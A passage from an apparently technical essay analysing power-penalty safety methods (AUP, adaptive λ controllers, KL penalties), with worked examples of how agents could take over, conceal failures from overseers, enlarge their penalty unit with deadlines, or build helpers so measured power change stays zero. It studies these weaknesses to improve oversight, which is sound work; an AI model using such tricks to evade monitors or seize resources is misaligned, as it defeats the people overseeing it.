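| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 0.57 | 8.2% | 332.2 | 0.76 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 0.49 | 12.0% | 343.3 | 0.71 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | – | 30.0% | 435.0 | – |

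The realized rates are close to the targets. At the 5 per cent target, both are slightly too high, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. If the safe threshold were 0.8, for instance, the bound for 100 decisions would still allow a rate of 14 per cent. The amount of reward lost to safety depends on the game. In *Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15 per cent target earned about as much as the unpenalized one, while in *Pendragon* it earned a fifth less.

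Matching the target rate is weak evidence that the overseers are good, because the controller raises λ until the rate comes down, even if that makes the agent avoid harmless actions too. With better overseers, the agent would earn more reward at the same rate. The table also includes only violations that an AI model detected. The same model played the game, though it judged the actions in separate calls.

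In the coding experiment, targets of 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 per cent produced actual rates of 1.3, 5.0, 9.7, 14.0, 17.0 and 21.0 per cent.

Overman and Bayati also compared CCO with a fixed coefficient. In their test, an agent crosses a grid of 120 cells where eight species live, and it does harm when it enters an occupied cell. Animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, with a full cycle every 50 steps. The overseers are Q-functions, one per species, as in the original AUP. One agent had a fixed λ of 0.2, and the CCO agent had a target rate of 22.5 per cent. Both then walked for 70 steps through the same summer and winter grids.

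| Season | Agent | Harm (animals) | Longest wait (steps) | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed λ | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | Adjusted λ | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed λ | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | Adjusted λ | 55 | 12 | 36 |

The agent with the fixed coefficient waited for long periods even in winter, when there was little to harm. Over longer runs, the two agents had nearly equal violation rates (22.5 and 22.9 per cent), but the agent with the adjusted coefficient earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the other, and its violation rate varied far less between runs.

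This supports the claim that an adjustable λ works better when conditions change, but the advantage is more in reward and consistency than in safety. Over the two walks, the adjusted agent harmed 116 animals and the fixed one 107. The controller's loss is 1 for any step that causes harm, whether to one animal or to ten, so it does not specifically discourage the steps that harm the most animals. The comparison also omits AUP's unit, which might have helped the fixed agent as the number of animals changed.

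### One catastrophe within an acceptable average

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. They see it as an addition to monitoring individual actions.

The three-plan example shows the difficulty if each plan is a single decision, a takeover has a loss of 1, and everything else has a loss of 0. Suppose designers cautiously start at λ = 0.5, with a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5 per cent. The agent does nothing at first. As λ falls by 0.005 per decision, the agent begins the useful task and later moves on to the larger one. At the 98th decision λ has fallen to 0.015, and the agent takes over. One failure in 98 decisions is a rate of about 1 per cent, so the controller is still well within its guarantee. If people could reverse the takeover, λ would jump to 0.11, and the agent would take over again at every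 20th decision, which matches the 5 per cent target.

The controller keeps lowering λ until something goes wrong, so it can find the dangerous level only by crossing it. In the step-by-step search, designers can at least stop at the first useful setting, but the controller keeps lowering λ past that point.

Setting the target to zero would prevent this, because λ would then never fall. But the agent's behavior would depend on λ's starting value. At 0.5 the agent would stay idle forever, at 0.35 it would perform the useful task forever, and at 0.01 it would take over in its first decision. Designers would again have to choose a safe coefficient in advance. A limit of zero may also be impossible to meet. *ReLOAD* (2023), a study of constrained reinforcement learning, explains that the multiplier then keeps rising and training increasingly ignores the task reward.

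A controller can meet its safety target on average and still fail seriously, as a robot simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues shows. The robot had to cross a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from real video recordings. The controller adjusted the weight on avoiding people so that the robot would stay at least two metres from the nearest one on average. With step sizes from 100 to 1,000, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At a step size of 50, it collided with someone even though its average distance was 3.3 metres. The simulation covers only one scene, but it shows that a robot can be far from everybody most of the time and still come much too close for a moment.

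Averages are a sufficient measure of safety only in what Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a low-stakes setting. *Low-stakes alignment* defines this as a setting where people care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, and k the number of decisions before developers can retrain the system. The damage possible before any correction, ρ × k, must be small compared with everything at stake. If a decision can destroy at most a thousandth of the total value and retraining takes ten decisions, the loss is at most 1 per cent. This condition rules out AI systems that can quickly seize control of resources or corrupt their own training. A takeover violates it because a single decision can destroy everything at stake.

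A successful takeover can also break the assumption behind the bound. A higher λ helps after a failure only if the safe action is still safe and the agent is still under the controller. After a takeover, both conditions may no longer hold.

### Failures that nobody observes

The controller can respond only to failures that someone reports. Late reports are a minor problem. Overman and Bayati show that if every loss becomes known within D decisions, the allowance grows by D. With a delay of up to 100 decisions, the 26 extra failures in the earlier example become 126. Random errors that cancel out on average also matter little in the long run, because their effect on the average shrinks as decisions accumulate. Errors that lean in one direction are worse, because if the reported loss can be wrong by up to σ each time, the long-run average can remain as much as σ above the target.

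If people notice only some of the failures and count the rest as successes, the reported failure rate is lower than the true rate. The controller then brings the reported rate to the target, and the true rate can settle at the target divided by the share of failures noticed.

| Share of failures noticed | True failure rate at a 5% target |
|---|---|
| All | 5% |
| Half | 10% |
| One in five | 25% |
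| One in twenty | 100% |

In the last row the agent could fail at every decision without λ rising over time.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse false reports for the same kind of update, which they use to control how often a set of predictions misses the right answer. Their error bound contains a term for the difference between the numbers of false alarms and missed failures. This term doesn't shrink with time unless the two kinds of error balance. When they flipped reports at random in an image-classification test, the system became too cautious, because successes were far more common than failures and most of the flipped reports were therefore false alarms. An agent that conceals its failures would produce only missed failures, and λ would drift downwards.

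Random checks can help if nobody has time to examine every decision. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a correction that divides each update by the probability of a check. If auditors examine one decision in ten, a failure they find raises λ by 0.95 instead of 0.095, and a clean result lowers it by 0.05. On average, λ moves as it would if every decision were checked, though in bigger jumps. Every decision must have some chance of being checked, a condition that also appears among the methods surveyed in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026). The correction doesn't help if auditors miss a failure in a decision they check, or if the agent can tell when a check is coming and behaves better then.

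Power is especially easy to miss because gaining it may do no visible harm. An agent that collects passwords it doesn't need causes no damage until it uses them. If the loss counts only damage, each such step looks like a success and lowers the penalty on the next. Christiano warns of a similar process even in low-stakes settings, where things could get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Designers could count gains in power as losses, but they would then need a way to detect gains that the penalty misses.

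## Checking whether a setting survives a more capable agent

A coefficient λ that restrains one agent may be too low for a more capable one, which can find more plans, get more reward from them, and sometimes carry them out with a smaller measured change in power. Designers who fix λ in advance therefore need a check they can repeat whenever the agent improves.

### The condition for a fixed coefficient

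A fixed λ keeps holding only if, for every catastrophic plan the more capable agent can find,

(reward of the plan − reward for doing nothing)/(total penalty before λ) < λ

The left-hand side is the plan's break-even coefficient. For the agent to stay useful, λ must also be below the break-even coefficient of at least one useful plan.

A more capable agent can break this condition even if the plans designers already know stay the same. Suppose the agent in the three-plan example discovers a large-scale fraud with a reward of 0.6 and a penalty of 1.2. The fraud's break-even coefficient is 0.5, higher than the useful task's 0.4, so no λ both deters the fraud and leaves the useful task worthwhile. Designers who tested only the takeover would still think any λ between 0.05 and 0.4 was safe. Raising λ as a precaution could make things worse by moving the fraud ahead of the larger task. At λ =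 0.1 the larger task scores 0.5 and the fraud 0.48, but at λ = 0.2 they score 0.3 and 0.36.

The margin for error is λ divided by the highest break-even coefficient among the catastrophic plans. Without the fraud, λ = 0.1 has a margin of 2, and the largest margin that still allows the useful task is just under 8. Changes in reward and penalty multiply, as do errors in estimating them, so a takeover that earns twice the reward at half the penalty uses up a margin of 4.

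### Ten times the reward or a ninth of the penalty

The next table applies several such changes to the three-plan example, without the fraud.

| What changes | Break-even coefficient of the takeover | Break-even coefficient of the useful task | Safe window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.4 |
| The takeover's reward rises from 1 to 10 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 0.4 | None |
| The takeover's penalty falls from 20 to 2.2 | 1/2.2 = 0.45 | 0.4 | None |
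| All rewards rise tenfold | 10/20 = 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 to 4 |
| All penalties fall to a ninth | 1/2.2 = 0.45 | 3.6 | 0.45 to 3.6 |

At λ = 0.1 the agent takes over in every row except the first. When only the takeover's reward or penalty changes, no λ allows the useful task while preventing the takeover. The useful task needs a λ below 0.4. With a takeover reward of 10, the takeover beats doing nothing at any λ below 0.5, and with a takeover penalty of 2.2, it is the best plan at any λ below about 0.45. When all the rewards or all the penalties change together, the range of workable λ values shifts but keeps the same proportional width, so a new λ would work as well as the old one did.

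Much smaller changes can make a particular setting fail. At λ = 0.1, an agent with the larger task available takes over if the takeover's reward exceeds 2.5 or its penalty drops below 5. An agent with no useful work takes over if the reward exceeds 2 or the penalty drops below 10.

A more capable agent might get a higher reward from a takeover because it plans better and gets more out of the same seized factories. It might also incur a smaller penalty by finding a route that the measure barely registers. If the unit is the attainable value after waiting, and the owners have made the agent nine times as powerful, all penalties fall because the same absolute gain counts for a ninth as much.

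### What a cap on reward prevents

Turner's answer to very large rewards was that utility can't exceed 1. This cap rules out the tenfold reward in the second row if designers enforce it by lowering any reward above 1 to 1. If they instead divide all rewards by ten, the takeover earns 1 but the useful task earns only 0.04. The break-even coefficients are then 0.05 for the takeover and 0.04 for the task, so the window is still empty.

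The cap works best when ordinary work can reach it. Suppose the useful task already earns the full reward of 1 at a penalty of 1. A takeover then adds nothing to the reward and 19 to the penalty, so the agent prefers the task at any λ above zero. Even if the task succeeds only 99 per cent of the time, a takeover can add at most 0.01 to the reward, and any λ above about 0.0005 deters it. Takeover is therefore much easier to deter when the agent can fully satisfy its goal than when it has a goal such as "make as much money as possible", for which more power always allows a better result.

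A cap on reward has no effect on the third row of the table, where the reward stays at 1 and only the measured penalty falls. The cap also has to apply to the total discounted reward, because with a cap of 1 per time step that total can still reach 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

### A one-time charge and a continuing reward

A power penalty applies while an agent gains power, but the agent can benefit from that power for as long as it keeps it. This matters most for agents that plan far ahead.

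Suppose an agent needs ten steps to seize a group of data centres and pays at most λ for each of them, roughly as it would under equation 5, Turner's last version of the own-goal penalty. From then on it earns 0.5 more per step than it otherwise would, and it pays nothing more, because waiting for a step no longer costs it any power. With the highest charge on every step, the break-even coefficient is

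0.5 × γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰)

For comparison, suppose an errand takes ten steps with the same charges and then pays 10 points once.

| Discount factor | Extra reward from the data centres | Total charge for the ten steps | Break-even coefficient of the data centres | Break-even coefficient of the errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 6.5λ | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 45 | 9.6λ | 4.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 495 | 10λ | 50 | 0.99 |

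At γ = 0.9, any λ between 0.27 and 0.54 deters the agent from seizing the data centres but lets it do the errand. To prevent the seizure, λ must be above about 5 at γ = 0.99 and above about 50 at γ = 0.999. The errand's break-even coefficient never reaches 1, because a longer horizon doesn't increase a reward that arrives only once. So at these longer horizons, any λ high enough to prevent the seizure also rules out the errand.

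Useful plans with lasting benefits fare better. A repair that incurs the penalty for one step and then earns 0.1 per step has a break-even coefficient of 9.9 at γ = 0.99 and 99.9 at γ = 0.999. At each discount factor, some λ would therefore permit the repair and prevent the seizure, but a λ of 8 chosen at γ = 0.99 would be far too low to prevent the seizure at γ = 0.999.

The required λ depends on the agent's speed as well as its foresight. When the penalty is about λ per step regardless of how much power the agent gains, a faster agent incurs a smaller total penalty for the same result. If a more capable agent can seize the data centres in two steps instead of ten, it is penalised twice instead of ten times, and the required λ at γ = 0.99 rises from about 5 to about 25.

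The 2018 penalty in *Towards a New Impact Measure* avoids this difficulty because it caps utility for the whole course of events, so the benefits can't add more than 1 however long they last.

### A thousandfold gain in many small steps

The unit can also weaken a penalty as an agent gains power. The original AUP experiments divided each change in attainable value by the value attainable after waiting, recalculated in every state. That value grows with the agent's power, so the penalty for the same absolute gain shrinks.

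To see how much this matters, suppose that opportunities to gain power arrive one at a time, unforeseen, and lapse if the agent waits. An opportunity that multiplies attainable value by 1 + x costs x before λ is applied. An agent that multiplies its power by 1,000 in a single step therefore pays 1,000 − 1 = 999. If it takes n equal steps instead, each step multiplies its power by the nth root of 1,000, and the total before discounting is

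n × (1,000^(1/n) − 1)

| Number of steps | Total with a unit that tracks current power | Total with a unit fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 61 | 999 |
| 10 | 10 | 999 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 999 |
| Infinitely many | 6.9 | 999 |

The total in the middle column approaches the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9. For a small gain, x is almost the same as ln(1 + x), and the logarithms of all the steps add up to ln 1,000 however the gains are divided. Since x is never smaller than ln(1 + x), no sequence of gains can bring the total below ln 1,000. With a fixed unit, the penalty increases at the same rate for every additional amount of power, so the total is 999 however the gains are divided.

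Under the tracking unit, each doubling of the agent's power adds about 0.69 to the penalty, no matter how powerful the agent already is. The tenth doubling adds 512 times as much power as the first but raises the penalty by the same amount. A millionfold gain therefore adds only twice as much to the penalty as a thousandfold one.

In the three-plan example, a takeover that incurs a penalty of 20 when done in one step multiplies the agent's power by 21. If the agent takes many small steps instead, the total penalty falls to ln 21, or about 3, and the break-even coefficient rises from 0.05 to 0.33. The window shrinks to 0.33 to 0.4, even though the takeover and its reward haven't changed. The penalty is smaller still if the opportunities don't lapse, because the agent then loses almost nothing by waiting.

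If reward has no cap, a coefficient that was large enough can become too small, as happened when the packing robot earned more per parcel. If the robot's owners expand the factory until the attainable value rises from 10 to 10,000, another 20 per cent improvement still incurs a penalty of 0.2λ, but the break-even coefficient rises from 9 to 9,000. If the unit had stayed fixed at its original size, the penalty would have grown with the reward, and the break-even coefficient would still be 9.

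With a fixed unit, though, an agent that has legitimately become 1,000 times as powerful incurs a penalty of 10λ instead of 0.01λ for a routine change of 1 per cent in its attainable value. If the routine work has not become more rewarding, the agent may stop doing it. Designers would then have to choose a larger unit, and each increase in the unit would reduce the penalty on further power gains.

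### Turner's argument for a constant budget

Turner expected recalculating the unit to help the designers. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* he imagined an agent with a solar system's worth of computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible). He argued that because the agent keeps re-estimating the effect of making one paperclip, the penalties and the impact budget should stay roughly the same.

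This argument is stronger than it might seem from the logarithm result, because Turner's unit depends on a fixed physical act. Suppose an agent acquires so many resources that one paperclip affects its attainable values only a thousandth as much as before. A plan that uses up the resources for 100 paperclips also has a thousandth of its former effect, so the ratio between the two effects is still 100. Likewise, if attainable values change smoothly with resources, acquiring enough material for a million more paperclips incurs a penalty of about a million units, provided this is a small addition to what the agent already has. An agent that grows in small steps is therefore penalized no less for being powerful, just as it would be with a unit fixed at the start.

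Turner also argued that the penalty might become more reliable as agents improve, because a less intelligent agent may not see how its abilities to achieve different goals are connected, and so may underestimate how much power an action would bring. He expected the method to become fully robust at some point before agents reached human level. He also conjectured that once an agent understood the benefits of improving itself, the penalty would heavily penalize any improvement that helps with many goals, so the agent would make only the minimal improvements its task required.

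But a constant budget doesn't guarantee constant safety. Turner noted that the agent with the computronium might make several times as many paperclips, since it could use its budget more efficiently. The same efficiency could help it take over. With a budget of N = 10, which corresponds to λ = 0.1, a takeover that uses 20 units exceeds the budget, but one that uses 2.2 units fits easily. Recalculating the unit keeps the size of a paperclip's effect up to date, but it can't prevent the agent from finding a plan that uses fewer units.

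The conjecture about self-improvement also covers only what the agent does to itself. When developers replace a model with a more capable one, the new agent starts with its new abilities and incurs no penalty for them. A budget remains safe only if, for each new model, every catastrophe would incur a penalty larger than the budget. This is the condition at the start of this section, with λ written as 1/N.

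### The Omni Test

The most demanding check on a safety measure assumes that the agent has no limits. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposed the Omni Test, under which an advanced AI should remain aligned, avoid catastrophe or fail safely even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome immediately.

Designers can apply the test without predicting that any AI will become omnipotent. The full article on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment, compares failing the test to having a bug in a rocket's software. If NASA engineers found that the engines would explode when four planets lined up in a certain way, they would fix the program, even if the planets weren't due to line up that way for a hundred years. An AI that would do harm if it had more power likewise has a flaw, and designers shouldn't rely on guesses about what it can't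 learn or do.

Turner reported that his 2018 measure passes, though only because of the rule that keeps the agent idle when ImpactUnit is zero.

The later own-goal penalties fail the test at every λ. An omnipotent agent's attainable value is at its maximum whether the agent acts or waits, so the increase in power is zero, and so is the penalty under equation 5. The agent would pursue its task without restraint, because the penalty discourages it from gaining power but not from using power it already has.

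This weakness also affects agents that aren't omnipotent. Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of an electricity grid. The agent did nothing to gain that control, so it isn't penalized for it. Under equation 5, it can cut off a city to supply its own data centre without penalty, as long as doing so doesn't make it better able to achieve its goal later. The original AUP might penalize some of the damage, since it also counts losses of ability. Designers who give an agent new access therefore have to repeat the check for the powers it will start with, even if the underlying model is the same.

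A fixed λ protects only up to some level of capability, and people disagree about how useful that is. In a discussion below the Arbital article, one commenter considered the related case of an AI system in which one part becomes much more capable than another. He gave little weight to the objection that a design that fails when the gap is large enough can't be trusted when it is small, as long as designers can say fairly precisely which gaps are small enough. By the same reasoning, a margin of 8 in λ would be acceptable if designers could tell when the agent was about to use it up. To do that, they would need to know the reward and penalty of the worst plan available, and nobody can reliably measure these for a capable agent.

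Arbital recommends that an AI should detect when it gains a capability nobody has approved, and pause until someone approves it. This is safer than relying on programmers to notice the change and press a pause button, because the AI might improve faster than they can react. Estimates of what the AI can do are still useful for backup measures, such as keeping its hardware in an enclosure that blocks radio signals. By this standard, a fixed λ with a known margin is also a backup measure.

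### How often designers would have to repeat the check

How fast AI systems improve gives a rough idea of how long a margin might last. The research organization METR measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length had been doubling every four months in METR's original plot.

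No one has measured how the reward and penalty of a takeover change as task length grows. The table below assumes that the takeover's break-even coefficient doubles either each time task length doubles or each time it quadruples. The coefficient starts at 0.05, its value in the original three-plan example.

| λ | Margin | Time until the margin is used up, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
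|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 0.2 | 4 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Just under 0.4 | 8 | 12 months | 24 months |

Under the faster assumption, even the strictest λ that still permits the useful task would remain strong enough for only a year. Designers would have to check λ before the margin runs out and before each new model's release, since capability can jump between models.

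The four-month doubling time seems fairly stable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR handles uncertainty about human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The estimated task lengths were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

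Two doublings of an AI system's time horizon can represent very different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are of nearly equal difficulty for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So designers can't assume that each doubling uses up the same share of the margin.

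Progress on test tasks may also overstate progress in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from company data that, between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. METR's own update offers similar evidence. Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. The margin may therefore last longer than the table suggests if a takeover depends mainly on judgement, but perhaps not if it depends mainly on finding flaws in software, where success is easy to check.

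The pace can also change between reviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a November 2026 METR report on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. If the takeover's break-even coefficient also rose twice as fast, a margin meant to last a year would last only six months. Designers would do better to repeat the check after a set increase in measured capability than on a fixed date. But the measurements may not keep up either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

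## When the agent can influence its own unit

An agent can also change the unit on purpose. If it doubles the unit, it halves its penalty for a given power gain, just as if the designers had halved λ. If the larger unit lasts, the penalty for every later gain is smaller too.

When the unit is the Q-value of waiting, the agent can enlarge it only by raising what it could attain after waiting, which normally incurs a penalty. Equation 5 instead divides by the value lost by waiting one step. The agent can enlarge this loss without gaining anything, by letting a situation arise in which a valuable opportunity will lapse unless the agent acts at once.

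### How a deadline makes power cheap

A reader of Turner's essay on equation 5 objected in the comments that if the best action available now is extremely valuable, a moderately good action receives a relatively small penalty, even though it also increases what the agent can attain. The agent would therefore have a reason to concentrate its opportunities in particular steps. The reader imagined an agent that sacrifices its ability to colonize distant galaxies to gain total control over the Milky Way.

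Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns 1 point per step, which gives it an attainable value of 100. At the next step it will have a single chance to seize a competitor's servers and raise its attainable value by 50. It also has a permit to open a mine, which would take a hundred steps of work. Starting the mine would add 5,000 to its attainable value. Until the agent starts it, the mine adds 4,950, because of the extra step of delay.

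Before the chance to seize the servers arrives, the agent can sign an agreement that cancels the permit unless work on the mine starts at that same step.

| | Without the deadline | With the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable value after starting the mine | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Attainable value after seizing the servers | 5,100 | 150 |
| Attainable value after waiting | 5,050 | 100 |
| Unit: 0.99 × (best value − value after waiting) | 49.5 | 4,950 |
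| Penalty for seizing the servers | 1.01λ | 0.0101λ |

The servers add 50 in both columns, but the deadline makes the unit a hundred times larger. Discounted by one step, the servers are worth 49.5 points. At λ = 100, the penalty for seizing them is 101 points without the deadline and about 1 point with it, so the agent seizes them only if it has signed the agreement. The deadline raises the break-even coefficient from 49 to 4,900.

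Equation 5 imposes no penalty for signing, because the agent's attainable value at the next step is 5,050 whether it signs or not. The agent also loses nothing it would have used. At λ = 100, a hundred steps of work on the mine would incur penalties of about 6,400 after discounting, more than the 4,950 the project is worth. The unit still includes the mine, because attainable value is what the agent could earn if it ignored the penalty.

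An agent without an unused permit would first have to create a large opportunity. That would increase its attainable value and could incur a penalty of about λ, as much as seizing the servers without a deadline. Each deadline also lowers the penalty for only one step, because equation 5 recalculates the unit at every step.

Going back to equation 3, which uses the Q-value of waiting as the unit, would reverse the incentive. The penalty for seizing the servers would be 0.01λ while the permit remains open and 0.5λ once the deadline applies, so the agent would gain by keeping a large project available even if it never intends to start it.

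### Turner's reply

Turner agreed that designers should inspect the equation for strange incentives, but thought they could test for them as well as rely on intuition. He suggested that this problem might not arise if reward stays between 0 and 1. He also expected a buffer between reasonable plans and catastrophes.

A cap on the total discounted reward does help, because the unit then can't exceed 1. The penalty on a gain is therefore at least λ times the gain, whatever deadlines the agent arranges. At λ = 1, the penalty for seizing the servers would cancel everything they bring in. But each preparatory step of an ordinary errand would then also incur a penalty of about 1 point, the most any task could earn.

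At lower settings, the cap protects better against large gains than against small ones. Suppose a takeover would raise attainable value by 0.5 and is the agent's best action. The takeover's penalty is normally about λ, and no deadline can bring it below 0.5λ. A gain of 0.01 can have the same normal penalty, but a deadline could reduce that penalty to 0.01λ. To exploit this, an agent would have to gain power in small steps, with a new deadline for each.

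The buffer is a weaker answer, because its size depends on the smallest penalty on any catastrophic plan, including plans in which the agent first enlarges its unit. Before relying on the buffer, designers would need to know how far enlarging the unit can lower the penalty on a catastrophe.

Turner's expectation also depended on how much reward reasonable plans can earn. He gave the example of an agent that sees a 40 per cent chance that people will let it have 95 per cent of the maximum reward at every step, in exchange for doing what they want. It expects 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 of the maximum. He was unsure about the case where a catastrophe is coming by default. He thought reasonable plans might then earn very little, because the agent would expect a disaster unless it took control.

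The reader complained more broadly that too many of Turner's choices were ad hoc, and that fixing one problem after another might never produce a safe formula. Turner replied that every change leading to equation 5 followed from the aim of penalizing power, except the choice of denominator. He chose the denominator by looking for a rescaling that makes sense in many situations and that an agent can't game to shrink the penalty. The deadline example suggests he hadn't fully succeeded. He didn't consider equation 5 safe for a highly capable agent either.

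In a later discussion, Turner said he would probably leave the unit out, since AUP had worked in SafeLife without one. Leaving it out removes the quantity the agent could manipulate, but the strength of a given λ then depends on the scale of the rewards again.

### Protecting the paperclip unit

*Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) anticipated some of this. To protect ImpactUnit, its paperclip-sized unit, it uses the lowest past estimate of the unit. If the agent expects an action to raise the unit, that action gets a penalty large enough to rule it out.

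Suppose making a paperclip normally changes the agent's attainable values by 0.001. Then someone threatens to switch the agent off unless it makes one, and the agent believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the person means it. If every goal is worth 1 while the agent is on and 0 once it is off, making the paperclip now changes those values by about 0.5. The running minimum keeps the unit at 0.001, when it would otherwise become 500 times larger. Turner mentioned odd beliefs about shutdown as one reason for this rule.

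The minimum protects the unit only after the agent has made an accurate estimate. If the threat already exists at the first estimate and covers all 50 similar acts that Turner suggested comparing, the unit starts at about 0.5 and stays there until a later estimate is lower. Designers could reduce this risk by having the agent make its first estimates in a setting they control.

The disqualifying penalty can fail in a different way, because it depends on what the agent expects. An agent with a poor model of the world may raise the unit by accident, and then only the running minimum prevents the larger value from taking effect.

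It is also unclear whether the rule should apply to each new estimate of the unit or to the running minimum of those estimates. Suppose an agent has enough wire for 1,000 paperclips and its job uses half of it. Each further paperclip then takes a five-hundredth of the remaining wire instead of a thousandth, so making one may have roughly twice the effect on attainable values. A rule applied to each new estimate would forbid the job because the job raises the estimate. The running minimum can never rise, so applying the rule to it would have no effect.

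A running minimum would stop the deadline trick under equation 5, but it would make the agent nearly useless. The effect of waiting legitimately varies from step to step, whereas the effect of a paperclip should be fairly steady. In the earlier solar plant example, the effect of waiting was only 0.09. If that became the permanent unit, every step of the 100-point errand would incur a penalty of at least 11λ instead of about λ. A single step in which waiting has little effect could make the agent give up most of its later work.

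Even with a secure unit, the agent could try to reduce the measured power change. Turner listed several ways to do this, such as taking early steps that offset later penalties or delaying an effect until after the penalty period. His proposed remedy, intent verification, disqualifies any action that doesn't make the agent's own task more attainable than doing nothing would.

This rule would catch the deadline agreement, which leaves attainable value at 5,050. But Turner noted that it works only if actions are small enough. If "go to the office and deal with the paperwork" counts as one action, the agent can sign the agreement and do something slightly useful at the same time. Combining the rule with equation 5 would also leave the agent little it could do, because intent verification requires progress towards the goal, while equation 5 penalizes any progress that makes the agent better able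 to reach the goal later.

### When the reference action helps the agent

The fraction in equation 5 measures both the power change and the unit against the reference action. Turner thought that even a randomly selected action could serve as the reference, as long as it doesn't systematically help the agent gain attainable value.

Waiting can become such an action. Suppose an agent sets up a program that buys servers whenever the agent sends no instructions. Its attainable value is then 150 whether it waits or buys the servers itself, so the measured increase is zero. The increase would be 50 if it were measured against pausing the program, which would leave the attainable value at 100. Under equation 5, the agent may be penalized about λ for setting up the program, but it receives no further penalty as the program keeps buying servers.

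A random reference action would make this harder, since the agent couldn't build its plans around waiting. Another reader proposed using one as a defence against an agent that builds a helper to do its work while the agent waits. The agent would then have to accept a large penalty or give its helper random orders.

Turner had considered the idea too, but he suspected it had a hidden flaw. If the agent can predict which action the procedure will select, it can look for situations in which that action is almost as good as the best one. Suppose the best action leads to an attainable value of 200, waiting leads to 100, and the agent knows that the selected action leads to 195. Equation 5 then doesn't penalize any action that leads to 195 or less, so the agent can gain 95 more than it would by waiting. The equation would still impose a penalty of about λ for reaching 200, but the agent can avoid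 it by giving up only 5 points.

The reader answered that designers could use the average over every action open to the agent instead of selecting one, which leaves nothing to predict. But the agent can influence the average, as the reader later acknowledged. Suppose it has 100 possible actions, of which one leads to 200 and the rest to 100.

| Actions that lead to 200 | Average attainable value | Increase from choosing 200 | Penalty with the average as the unit |
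|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 101 | 99 | 0.98λ |
| 95 of 100 | 195 | 5 | 0.03λ |

The agent could bring about the case in the second row by building a helper that treats nearly every signal as an order to continue. An agent with more actions may be able to turn more of them into such signals.

Using an average instead of waiting also means that a very high λ no longer ensures that the agent does nothing. If waiting is better than the average action, equation 5 penalizes waiting but not a below-average action.

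### When the agent restricts its own future actions

An agent can also change the attainable values themselves by limiting what it can do later. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a grid world where an agent earns a reward for reaching a blue button and incurs a penalty if it becomes better able to press a red one. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red button. If the agent first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can take this route without becoming better able to press the red button, so its penalty is zero. A more dangerous agent could build a powerful helper and program it to hold back only for as long as that keeps the agent's own measured abilities unchanged. The agent then does nothing, which is also the reference action, and its penalty stays at zero whatever the helper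 does. Armstrong told Turner that the trick also works against equation 5, because the agent can program the helper so that pausing its construction for a step does not reduce expected reward. No λ can restore the penalty in these cases, because the measured change is zero. Turner largely agreed, and thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution.

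## What fixed penalties have done in language-model training

Developers of large language models often train with a fixed penalty, but it measures how far a model drifts from a reference model, not how much power it gains. A model can drift far without gaining power, for example by answering everything in rhyme, and it can gain power with almost no drift, for example by asking for passwords that the reference model would also have asked for. Experience with this penalty is still useful because developers have tried many coefficients on models far larger than the agents in the small test worlds.

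### How the KL penalty works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to score well with it. The language model may exploit the reward model's errors. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the language model as it was before this stage. The objective is

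average reward − β × KL

The coefficient β plays the role of λ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each answer:

KL = sum over all answers of p × ln(p/p₀)

Here p is an answer's probability under the trained model, and p₀ is its probability under the reference model. KL is zero if the two models behave identically. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL is the nat.

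Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer 99 per cent of the time and a flattering one 1 per cent of the time. The reward model mistakenly gives 1 point for flattery and 0 for honesty. If training raises the share of flattery to 60 per cent, the drift is

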